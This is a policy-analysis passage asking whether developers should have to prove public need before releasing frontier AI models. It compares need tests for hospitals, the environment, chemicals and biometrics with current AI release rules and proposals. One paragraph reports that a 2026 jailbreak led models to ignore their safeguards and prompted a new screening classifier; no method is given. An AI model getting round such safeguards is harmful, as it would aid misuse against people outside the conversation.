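In June 2026 the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission unanimously backed changes to the policy on license-plate readers. The *July 2 Privacy Advisory Commission Agenda* (2026) shows that it also asked the police to report later on whether sharing the data more widely, with the public works department and the city attorney's office, had been effective. Giving permission before seeing the evidence is the reverse of what Datainspektionen required in Skellefteå. It is reasonable for a minor change that the city can undo, but it gives the police less reason to collect good evidence before they ask for permission.

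### What governments ask their own departments

National governments also require their departments to explain why they want an AI system. In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that strongly influence decisions about people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must write an impact assessment that states its purpose and expected benefit, supported by figures or a qualitative analysis. M-24-10, the memorandum that M-25-21 replaced, also required an agency that could not quantify the benefit to show that AI suited the task better than other strategies. A later memorandum on buying large language models, M-26-04 of December 2025, covers truthfulness and political neutrality, not need.

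Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment comes closer to a comparison with no action. Federal departments complete this questionnaire when they want to automate all or part of a decision about people or businesses. They state what benefits they expect, whether they considered alternatives without automation, and what would happen if they did not deploy the system. The score from the whole questionnaire determines which safeguards the department must adopt, but a weak answer about alternatives doesn't oblige anyone to refuse the system.

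The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard has separate fields for the benefits of a tool, the process it replaced and the alternatives considered. A department publishes the completed record so that outsiders can judge its reasons, but nobody has to approve the record.

| Scheme | Expected benefit | Alternatives | Consequence of a poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, for biometric data | Yes | Yes | Regulator can stop the use |
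| Oakland | Yes | Yes | Council must refuse |
| US, M-25-21 | Yes | Not a separate finding | Agency may have to improve its assessment |
| Canada | Yes | Yes, including no deployment | No automatic refusal |
| UK transparency records | Yes | Yes | Public criticism |

Many departments were slow to publish any records. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the UK government had published only 33 transparency records by that January, although the standard had applied to central departments for about a year. This is evidence of poor coverage, but it is little guide to how well departments reasoned in the records they did publish.

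The data protection cases give more evidence about the quality of the assessments. In Skellefteå, the school board's risk assessment concluded that the sensitive data needed no special assessment, and Datainspektionen found that it had left out proportionality. Serco had done more work, but it could not back up its central claim about abuse. Both assessments came to light because a regulator was already investigating, so they may be worse than average. Still, they suggest that an organization that has already chosen a technology will find it hard to describe the alternatives fairly.

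### Power plants for data centers

State utility commissions judge need at an earlier stage, by testing whether projected demand for electricity (D) exceeds existing capacity (K). Data centers have made these projections much less certain. A developer looking for the best site may ask several utilities for power but build in only one place. If a developer that needs 1,000 megawatts applies to three utilities and each includes the request in its forecast, the region appears to need 3,000 megawatts.

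Commissions usually respond by asking for proof that the customer is real, such as a signed contract with a minimum payment. In August 2025 Louisiana's commission voted 4–1 to let the utility Entergy build three gas plants, mainly to serve a data center for Meta. Meta had signed a 15-year contract, but gas plants can run for 30 years or more. Suppose a plant costs $3 billion and the utility recovers the cost evenly over 30 years. If the data center closes when its contract ends, other customers may have to cover the remaining $1.5 billion unless a new user appears.

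Georgia's Public Service Commission approved about 10,000 megawatts of new capacity in December 2025, most of it for data centers. Its staff had advised approving only about a third of that outright, because they doubted that all the forecast demand would appear. Both were trying to determine whether demand would exceed existing capacity, but they disagreed about how much demand there would be. Forecasting demand is a bigger problem here than it was for Kentucky's planners with psychiatric beds, since a handful of companies can change a whole state's forecast by moving their projects.

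None of this tests whether the public needs the AI. A commission treats a data center's demand for electricity like that of a steelworks. If the customer will pay and the grid is short of power, the commission considers the power plant needed, whether the computers will develop medicines or generate advertisements.

In early 2026, legislators in several states introduced bills to pause construction of large new data centers, including a New York bill that proposed a pause of at least three years. Such a moratorium temporarily blocks all these projects without comparing them, usually to give officials time to study the effects on electricity bills, water and land. It limits AI only indirectly, because a developer can build in another state or run a new model in existing data centers.

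In each of these tests, officials know who wants to do what. The ICO could compare face scans to ID cards because Serco wanted to record its employees' hours, and the Marseille court could compare gates to badges because the region wanted to control who entered two schools. Utility commissions judge a particular plant of a known size. None of these tests covers a general-purpose model, which has many deployers and no single purpose to measure an alternative against.

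## How frontier models are released now, and proposals to require a justification

A developer can release a frontier model in the European Union or the United States without showing that anybody needs it. The laws passed by the end of 2026 address catastrophic and systemic risk, mostly by requiring developers to assess and report it. To prevent misuse, some companies reserve their strongest models for approved users, a restriction that resembles a test of need but has a different purpose.

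### What developers must show before a release

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, but it doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model. The Commission can later order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

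Most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025, although Meta refused to sign it. Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They must also send the EU's AI Office a report with their reasons for proceeding. It must explain why the risks are acceptable and with what safety margin, what conditions would make that conclusion wrong, and how the company reached its decision, including whether outsiders contributed. The required explanation does not cover the model's benefits, so a developer can justify proceeding without identifying any.

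The code does allow one comparison with existing models. A developer can do less testing if it shows that its new model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. Close resemblance to an existing model therefore makes release easier under the code, whereas it would count against the applicant under a need test.

The AI Act contains a need test only for police use of live face recognition in public places, which must be strictly necessary for a listed purpose, such as finding a missing person. Police must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be if they did not use the system. US agencies study the same kind of no-action alternative in environmental reviews, but the act doesn't require one for the release of a general-purpose model.

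California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Before or at release, the developer must also publish a report that includes the model's intended uses. This is the law's closest equivalent to a purpose-and-need statement, but the developer doesn't have to show that the model serves those uses better than an older one. A phrase such as "writing, coding and research" would probably be enough. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, but it can't refuse a release.

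New York came closer to a substantive test. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That wording might have allowed arguments about a model's benefits, because US courts often decide whether a risk is reasonable by weighing it against the usefulness of the activity and the burden of avoiding the risk. Governor Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

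Company frameworks sometimes take rivals into account, but mainly when they measure harm. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Meta's February 2025 framework reserved its most serious risk level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that gave attackers nothing new would fall below it. Both companies subtract the harm that would happen anyway. If they also subtracted the benefits that people would get anyway, they would often find that rival models already supply most of them.

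### Who gets Mythos and who gets Fable

Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organizations that want Mythos must apply and show that they work on beneficial applications in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's general models block most cybersecurity work because the skills that let a defender find and fix a flaw also let an attacker exploit it. Security teams can apply to a verification programme with three tiers of access, choosing the tier that best suits their work. Anthropic has a separate programme for biomedical organizations.

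This resembles a need test because applicants have to give a reason for wanting access. But Anthropic assesses whether the user needs fewer safeguards, not whether the world needs the model. Every tier also includes Anthropic's most capable models, so a security team whose work Claude Sonnet 5.5 could handle still gets Mythos 5.1. In Oakland or under EU data protection law, an official would at least have to consider the weaker tool.

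The history of the two models also suggests that their release depended on safety. Anthropic at first gave access to only a handful of organizations because it decided that no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that a public version followed less than three months later. By then Anthropic had built safeguards that it considered sufficient, while the public's need for the model had not grown much.

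Anthropic weighed benefit against harm when it designed those safeguards. The first public version, Fable 5, passed questions on certain topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set the safeguards conservatively so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company's other options included waiting until it could tell harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately, or releasing the model with looser safeguards. It compared these options in private, but an alternatives analysis would have required it to publish the comparison.

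In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the discovery of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. The models returned by July 1 with a new classifier, a program that screens requests and answers. It blocked that jailbreak in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

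### Pauses and capability limits

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", as quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The condition for ending the pause concerns only safety, regardless of how much a new model would add to those already on sale.

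The release pause is separate from the six-week training delay that Amodei announced in the same essay, although CyberScoop's report conflates them. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, explains that the training delay is mainly to give Anthropic time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how well it behaves as its developers intend. The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model, in effect a restricted internal release, while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

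OpenAI proposed a different kind of limit on the same day. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time.

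They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the word that comes next a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and it is as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

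A capability limit, even one that used a better measure, would differ from a need test because it would treat two equally capable models alike, even if one would speed up medical research and the other would merely duplicate a rival's product. It would hold back both until the developer proved that the safeguards were ready. A need test would also put the burden of proof on the developer, but for need instead of safety.

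### Unlawful until justified

The academics Malgieri and Pasquale went further in *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), proposing that some AI systems should be "unlawful by default". The following year they developed the idea into a licensing scheme. A developer would first assess its system's risks and certify the result itself. If the assessment showed a high risk, the developer would need approval from a regulator, such as a data protection authority, before selling the system. The developer would also publish its justification, or a summary of it, and the regulator would reconsider the risks from time to time.

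The applicant would have to meet five criteria: security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. Four of these describe the quality of the system. Appropriateness comes closest to a test of need, along with a separate requirement that the system's purposes be legitimate, but a legitimate purpose can still be trivial. If employers already had several good products for ranking job candidates, a regulator applying the unmet-demand rule would refuse another equally good one. Yet that product might well meet all five criteria if it ranked candidates accurately and fairly, kept their data secure and let them correct mistakes.

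Malgieri and Pasquale took their definition of high risk from the draft EU AI Act, which listed products such as medical devices and fields such as policing, education and employment. They wanted to start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, and suggested applying some of the requirements to systems that are used by or affect more than a million people. The draft Act's list has no category for frontier models, but any widely used frontier model would pass the million-person threshold within days of release.

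One of their arguments for deciding before release is based on a case from early 2023, when the Italian data protection authority blocked Replika, an AI companion app, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right, but they point out that many users were distressed because they had come to depend on the systems. By then the authority could not prevent one harm without causing another. A decision before release would have avoided this problem, because nobody would have been using the systems yet.

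This argument holds for a companion app, where the dependence is emotional and the harm falls mainly on the user. It is weaker for a frontier model with close rivals, because most people who lose access can switch. It also requires that the regulator could have recognized the problem in advance, but the Italian authority acted only after seeing both products in use.

### Showing that AI is better than the alternatives

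Tomasz Hollanek of the University of Cambridge and colleagues included the question of need in the High-risk EU AI Act Toolkit, a voluntary resource they designed for companies whose systems face the act's stricter rules. They call their approach "pro-justice" because it draws on feminist and anti-racist criticism of technology, particularly of the habit of treating social problems as technical ones.

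The toolkit starts with whether to build the system at all, which the act does not address. A development team defines the problem, considers whether inequality or injustice contributes to it, and describes how AI would address it. Providers must then show that an AI system is more effective and desirable than the other solutions considered. For example, a company that wanted to shorten waiting times at a clinic might have to compare a chatbot with hiring another receptionist.

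That comparison is much like Oakland's third finding for surveillance technology, but it comes earlier, before the company has spent money on the system. Companies choose whether to use the toolkit, though, so "must" applies only to those that do. Hollanek and colleagues cite studies showing that people in industry seldom use AI ethics toolkits, often because academics wrote them without consulting industry. Hollanek's team worked with a company and consulted product managers to avoid this. Even a well-designed toolkit leaves the decision to a team that may lose its project if it answers no.

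Hollanek and colleagues intended their method for high-risk systems with a stated use. A frontier model has no single purpose, so the method would be better suited to a hospital deploying the model than to the company that trained it.

### Proposals for frontier models

Most proposals aimed at frontier models address safety but not need. *Safe before Sale* (2023), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, drew lessons for foundation models from how the FDA approves medicines and medical devices in the United States. The comparison points towards a need test, because a company must prove that a new medicine is both safe and effective before selling it. But the FDA judges whether a medicine works for a stated condition. A developer applying to release a general-purpose model would have to choose which of thousands of uses to prove the model works for, or prove it for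 each use in turn.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines US legislation with five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-like access, limits on using AI to improve AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that government agencies or organizations they license would carry out the tests. Under a substantive safety standard, the government could block a release or internal use that would "present an unacceptable risk to the public".

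Amodei gives a reason for leaving benefit out. People who ask whether AI's benefits are worth its risks treat the risk as fixed, but he thinks it depends heavily on how developers build and test their models. A regulator that only compares benefit (B) with risk (R) may therefore neglect the chance to reduce R. This is a fair criticism of the net benefit rule, but it applies less to a comparison with alternatives, which covers how to release a model as well as whether to release it.

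Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports giving the government power to block releases. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects its decisions to be disputed because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. But Lifland thinks this would still be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own activities in the public interest. That is a reason for the government, rather than companies, to weigh the benefits, although neither Lifland nor Amodei says how an agency should do it.

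In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts the premise that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the economic and social effects, but considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence. If Mowshowitz is right, an honestly applied safety test would block the most advanced models, and a need test would matter mainly for less advanced ones.

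The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) is the best-known proposal with a condition beyond safety. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The buy-in condition would let people refuse a technology they did not want, even if experts considered it safe. This would be a need test decided by public opinion, without evidence of benefit or comparison with alternatives, and the statement does not explain how to measure buy-in. There seems to be no detailed proposal to make developers prove to a regulator that the public needs a frontier model.

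### Lost innovation and the value of waiting

The most common objection to these proposals is that they would delay or prevent useful products. Scholars at the International Center for Law and Economics, a US research group skeptical of much regulation, and at the Cato Institute generally prefer to let companies release a technology and act on harms once there is evidence of them. A regulator that waits can see how people use the product.

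The value of requiring a justification before release depends on whether the regulator can reverse a mistake. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of bringing 10 units of benefit and a 40% chance of doing 8 units of harm. Refusing it gives zero, and releasing it permanently gives an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. If the regulator can withdraw a harmful model after only 1 unit of harm, the average rises to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6. The regulator could also run a restricted trial first to find out whether the model is beneficial or harmful. If the trial does no harm but the delay reduces the benefit by 1 unit, the average is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4.

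| Average result | Model can be withdrawn | Model cannot be withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Release now | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Restricted trial first | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The objection therefore holds for a closed model that the developer can switch off, at least if somebody notices the harm quickly, but not for a model with downloadable weights, where the trial does nearly twice as well as immediate release. The trial is also the better choice for a closed model, in the first column, if withdrawing a harmful model harms its users by more than half a unit, as it might if they depend on it the way Replika's users did. Outright refusal does worst in both columns, which supports critics who object to need tests that end that way.

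The example assumes that a trial reveals the truth, but a trial with security professionals is unlikely to reveal what teenagers will do with a model.

The review itself also takes time. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Fable 5.2 153 days later, on November 9. Connecticut's hospital agency takes about 140 days from public notice to decision. If Anthropic had begun a equally long process for Fable 5 on June 9, the decision would have come in late October, when Fable 5.1 was already on sale and Fable 5.2 was two weeks away. A regulator could avoid some of this delay by approving a class of models once, as UK ministers do with uses of radiation.

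### Free speech

In the United States, the First Amendment makes it hard for the government to require a licence for speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to stop a film and bear the burden of proving that the law does not protect it. The central feature of a need test is that the applicant bears the burden of proof, which may be unconstitutional if releasing a model counts as speech.

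Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is protected speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government required an export licence. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the program's source code was expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before they did. A model's weights are a harder case because people don't read them to exchange ideas, as programmers do with source code. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's death, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

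A need test is more exposed to a First Amendment objection than a safety test is. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the government argued that whether the First Amendment protects a category of speech should depend on weighing the speech's value against its social costs. The Supreme Court called that idea "startling and dangerous". A regulator would be doing something similar if it decided whether the public needs a model that writes novels or argues about politics. If it instead decided whether the model helps people make nerve gas, it could point to a specific harm unrelated to anyone's opinions.

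Supporters of licensing can reply that the regulator would be controlling a product, and that most of its functions have little to do with expression. States license doctors and lawyers, whose work is largely talking, although the Supreme Court has become more protective of professional speech. A narrow law would be legally safer. It could apply only to abilities such as finding flaws in software, exclude the model's opinions from review, set short deadlines and give the applicant a quick appeal. Such a law would cover restricted access to Mythos better than a general review of whether another chatbot is needed.

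### Who may decide what is needed

If Congress lets an agency decide whether a model is needed, the Constitution also requires Congress to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Supreme Court precedent suggests that "need" would qualify, though critics might call it too vague. In 1943 the Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's power to license radio stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity", which is hardly more precise. In 2025 it rejected another challenge to a broad delegation, over a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service, though three justices dissented.

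The radio decision is less useful on the question of free speech. The Court accepted licensing partly because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted to broadcast, so someone had to choose among the applicants. But two companies can release similar models without interfering with each other.

An agency could not easily create a need test without a new law. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies have needed clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, and controlling the release of frontier models would surely qualify. Congress would also have to decide whether states could adopt their own tests. Lotz reports that states have led AI regulation and that federal policymakers are still debating whether to override state laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set mainly a minimum standard, leaving states free to be stricter in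 most areas. If Congress overrides state safety laws, it will probably override any state need test too.

### Competition with China

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers. A milder version of this argument applies to a need test. If a US regulator refuses a model, some would-be users will turn to a foreign one, and the American developer will lose revenue that would have paid for research.

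The loss depends on which activity the regulator delays. If the test covered only sales to the public, a developer could still train the model and use it for its own research, so the developer would lose money but technical progress would slow little. A test that also covered use by the developer's staff would slow research directly. Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each new model for AI research. AI able to automate such research fully would arrive about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks respectively. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the wait applies to every small improvement.

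Amodei answers the China objection by arguing that the United States has other ways to slow China down, such as controls on chip exports, and that its lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees. Lifland thinks the necessary precautions would take many years, much longer than the lead allows. He would pause AI research now in order to negotiate a slowdown with China.

Both replies concern safety and are less persuasive when applied to a need test. A country might accept a two-month delay to avoid a catastrophe, but it has less reason to accept one to find out whether a safe model duplicates another. Refusing a duplicate would do little harm to the country's competitive position, because users could get the same abilities from an American rival. But the review would also hold back models that aren't duplicates, which matter most to the competition, and the regulator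 would have to tell them from duplicates before anyone had used them.

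## What the cases share, and which conditions frontier AI meets

A regulator that wants to refuse duplicate models has to recognize them before anyone has used them. Officials have faced similar problems with hospital beds, chemicals and medicines, and the table compares eight of their tests.

| Test | What counts as need | Who must prove it | Can competitors object? | Must officials refuse if it fails? | Time to decide | Can the decision be revised? |
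|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital certificates, US states | Demand above existing capacity | Applicant | Yes, formally, in most states | Yes | Kentucky: 5.4 months unopposed, 10.2 opposed | Unused certificates can lapse |
| Environmental review, US | A purpose the agency states itself | Nobody, but the agency must compare alternatives | Anyone may comment | No | 2.2 years to a final statement (median, 2024) | Yes, until somebody builds the project |
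| Wetland permits, US | No practicable, less harmful alternative | Applicant | Anyone may comment | Yes | 253 days for an individual permit | Seldom, once the wetland is filled |
| Essential uses of CFCs | Necessary for health, safety or society, with no feasible substitute | Nominating government | Industry experts advise | Yes | At least nine months | Yes, every year |
| Radiation, UK | Benefit greater than harm to health | Applicant | Through public consultation | Yes | About 20 months for the Rolls-Royce reactor | Yes, on important new evidence |
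| Medicines, Norway, 1941–1993 | An improvement on drugs already on sale | Company | No, officials met in private | Yes | No figure available | Yes, every five years |
| Biometric data, EU and UK | No less intrusive way to achieve the purpose | Organization using the data | No | Yes | Up to 14 weeks if the organization consults the regulator | Yes, the regulator can stop the use later |
| Surveillance technology, Oakland | Benefits above costs, and no better alternative | City department | Anyone may speak at the hearing | Yes | Up to 90 days for the commission, then a council vote | Yes, after annual reports |

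The times are only roughly comparable because some are averages, the reactor's comes from a single case, and the nine months for CFCs is the notice period that the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25* requires before the meeting at which the decision is made.

### Patterns in the table

The tests seem to work best when a product has a narrow use and officials can list its substitutes, as with inhaler propellants and Serco's face scans. But a narrow use isn't enough. Psychiatric beds have about as narrow a use as anything in the table, yet Kentucky refused a hospital that wanted more of them and then loosened its rules. Kentucky counted licensed beds, whereas the treaty's experts looked at how well each substitute worked. This pattern is suggested but not proven, because the eight tests come from different fields and have no shared measure of success.

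Only the hospital laws give competitors rights like those of a party at a trial, so the table can't separate the effect of competitors' objections from that of the rest of the law. The Kentucky ambulance cases are still the best evidence that objections protect incumbents. Six states give competitors no formal role, and comparing them with the others would help, but Slivinski and Mitchell show that those six have little in common. Indiana and Nebraska regulate so little that competitors have little at stake. In New Jersey, New York and Louisiana, officials have wide discretion, which invites informal opposition. Michigan's detailed criteria leave competitors less to argue about.

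Competitors can also help the public, as the makers of CFC-free inhalers did when they showed that substitutes worked.

Environmental review is the only test in the table that never requires officials to refuse, and the evidence that it changes designs is mixed. Ruple and Capone found that approved oil and gas projects did much less damage than the ones companies first proposed. In *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, Ulibarri, Scott and Perez-Figueroa (2019) trained software to sort the sentences in impact statements for 27 California water and energy projects into seven subjects, such as water, habitat and climate change. After public comment, the final statements were a median of 23 pages longer than the drafts, but the balance between subjects had hardly changed.

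This measures text, not designs, so an agency could move a road away from a river without changing how many sentences mention water. Ulibarri and colleagues also cite a study in which the impact statement had little influence on the final decision, but the working group formed to write it did influence the decision.

Procedural tests may well change designs more often than they stop projects, but nobody has counted both. Bennon and Wilson think it reasonable to assume that an agency that must study harm will cause somewhat less of it, but they think nobody can prove this without seeing a world in which NEPA never became law. The threat of a lawsuit may matter more than the analysis. In a survey they cite, US Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of litigation above likely environmental impacts when deciding whether a project needed a full environmental impact statement.

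### Approving too much and refusing too much

A regulator can err by approving a bad release or by refusing a good one. Let q be the probability that a release is bad, meaning that it would do more harm than good. Let H be the net harm if the regulator approves a bad release, and G the net benefit people lose if it refuses a good one.

- **Expected loss from approving:** q × H
- **Expected loss from refusing:** (1 − q) × G

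The regulator should refuse if the first figure is larger, which happens when q is greater than G ÷ (G + H).

Suppose a good model would bring 1 unit of net benefit a month and a bad one would do 1 unit of net harm a month. The regulator reconsiders any refusal after a year, so G is 12. If the developer hosts the model itself, the regulator can notice the harm and have the model withdrawn after three months, so H is 3. The regulator should then refuse only if the chance that the model is bad is above 12 ÷ 15, or 80%. If the developer publishes the weights, people may go on using copies for three years, so H is 36 and the regulator should refuse if the chance is above 12 ÷ 48, or 25%. If the model is equally likely to be good or bad, the regulator should approve hosting it but not publishing its weights.

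Refusals do less harm if the regulator reconsiders them sooner. If it does so after three months, G falls to 3, and the cut-off falls to 50% for the hosted model and about 8% for published weights. This assumes that the regulator learns something in the meantime, perhaps from a restricted release or from similar models abroad.

Hosted access can be withdrawn and restored, as happened with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026. But withdrawal only prevents further harm. It can't reverse deaths that have already happened, and it hurts people who have come to depend on the model. A hosted model also can't be recalled once someone has stolen its weights, so H is low only if the developer's security is good.

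Wrongful refusals are hard to see because the people who would have benefited seldom know it. Officials can count the applications they refuse. North Carolina, for example, refused hospital projects worth about $1.48 billion between 2012 and 2022, according to Courtemanche and Garuccio. But officials can't count the providers who never applied, as Slivinski and Mitchell point out, and products that nobody developed are even harder to count.

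Antibiotics are an example. *An antibiotic's journey from marketing authorization to use, Norway* (Årdal, Blix and colleagues, 2017) examined nine new antibiotics that Norway authorized between 2005 and 2015, after the need clause had ended. Norway has so little antibiotic resistance that its doctors seldom prescribe newer antibiotics, which helps keep those drugs effective. But companies also learn from this that new antibiotics have little commercial value, although patients with rare or emerging infections may still need them.

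Wrongful approvals can also be hard to see if the harm is spread thinly. For example, a slightly radioactive household product might kill five people a year, and nobody could identify who they were.

Wrong approvals and wrong refusals are both easier to detect when another country makes the opposite choice. Norwegian officials learned that they had been right to refuse benoxaprofen because other countries approved it and then withdrew it. A country that refused a frontier model would soon see what benefits it had given up if its neighbors allowed the model. If every country applied the same test, they would lose this evidence.

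### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Frontier AI meets two of the conditions for a workable need test fairly well. Its developers are few and large, and much of the harm would fall on outsiders. It meets the other conditions poorly, or only for some kinds of release.

Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, and a test of need that let the developer choose a single use would be too easy to pass. Norwegian officials required a new cephalosporin to be the best choice for some group of patients, but almost any new frontier model will be the best choice for some user. Need is easier to test for a restricted release, because a security team that applies for access can describe its work, and an official can check whether an older model would be good enough for it.

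Once a model is on sale, its developer can measure demand by counting requests and revenue. Before that, any forecast depends on the model's price and abilities. A cheaper model attracts tasks that nobody would have paid for at the old price. Spare capacity is just as hard to measure, because unused capacity on a weaker model doesn't help with tasks that model can't do. If Roemer's law holds for AI, heavy use doesn't prove need.

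Most existing procedures are too slow for a developer like Anthropic, which replaced Fable 5 twice in 153 days. The median environmental impact statement finished in 2024 took about five times that long, and the Council on Environmental Quality reports that agencies finished only 41% of that year's statements within two years. Even the shorter environmental assessments that the Department of Transportation began and completed between 2021 and 2023 took 9.6 months on average, and that average excludes any still unfinished. Hospital reviews are faster, though Courtemanche and Garuccio report that nearly all states with certificate-of-need laws take at least 60 days for a formal review, and many take more than 100. If a developer kept to Anthropic's pace, a 60-day review would leave a model about three months on sale before its second successor arrived.

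The small number of developers makes a review more affordable. Legal and consulting bills that would stop a small clinic are trivial beside the cost of training a frontier model. But rich applicants can afford to lobby and to oppose each other's applications, and a regulator that sees only a few applications a year will learn slowly from its mistakes. If the test also covered deployers, such as hospitals and banks that build a model into their systems, there would be many applicants, some of them small.

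Harm to outsiders is the best reason to demand some benefit in return for the risk. In this respect, frontier AI resembles radiation more than hospitals, whose surplus beds mainly cost money. People who never use a model could still be harmed by a cyberattack carried out with it. The reason is weaker for emotional dependence, which mostly harms the user. Harm to outsiders is also a reason for a stricter safety limit or legal liability, either of which could protect them without anyone having to judge what the public needs.

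A test of need is weaker when only one country applies it, because users can turn to foreign rivals. Patients can cross a state border for an MRI scan, and Norwegian doctors could import drugs their own government had refused. A model hosted abroad is even easier to reach, unless the government blocks it. If users can switch to a foreign model, refusing a domestic one prevents less harm and deprives them of less benefit, but the domestic developer still loses the sale. The Montreal Protocol reduced this problem by binding many countries at once, but no comparable treaty covers frontier models.

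### Is AI development like the medical arms race?

Like hospitals in the medical arms race, AI developers compete on technology and value the prestige of having the best model. Investors can cover their costs for a time, much as insurers once covered hospitals' costs. A developer that has paid for data centers needs to keep them in use, and it may know better than its customers whether they need its newest model.

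The comparison with hospitals fails on price because companies that use AI, unlike insured patients, pay the bill themselves and can try a cheaper model first. Developers compete on price, as Anthropic did when it made Fable 5.2 considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1. Spare capacity is also less wasteful in AI, because a data center can quickly switch to a different model, while a half-empty maternity ward is hard to use for anything else.

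Hospitals in an arms race waste money, but AI developers in a race may cut short their safety testing. A need test could make this worse. Once a regulator had approved one model, the next developer would have to show that its own added something to what was already available, as the makers of later cephalosporins had to in Norway. If two developers had similar models nearly ready, each would have a strong reason to finish testing quickly and apply first.

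The history of the medical arms race also suggests an alternative to restricting entry. Evidence for the arms race faded once insurers stopped simply repaying hospitals' costs. If the change in payment was the reason, better incentives achieved what entry restrictions were meant to. The equivalent for AI would be to penalize unsafe releases directly.

### Possible remedies

**Barring competitor objections** would remove the part of hospital certificate-of-need laws that critics dislike most. But rivals have information the regulator needs, such as what their own unreleased models can do. The regulator could require them to provide it without giving them a right to demand a hearing or appeal. The ban would have to continue after approval, because in Oklahoma an interested party can ask the state to reconsider a certificate it has already granted. The regulator would also need detailed criteria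 like Michigan's, or rivals would lobby in private.

Someone would still have to check the applicant's claims. For wetlands permits, a second agency does some of this checking. In its July 2015 report, the EPA said it had reviewed 81% of new permit notices in detail and sent the Corps comments on 14%. An agency with no commercial interest in AI could do the same for model releases.

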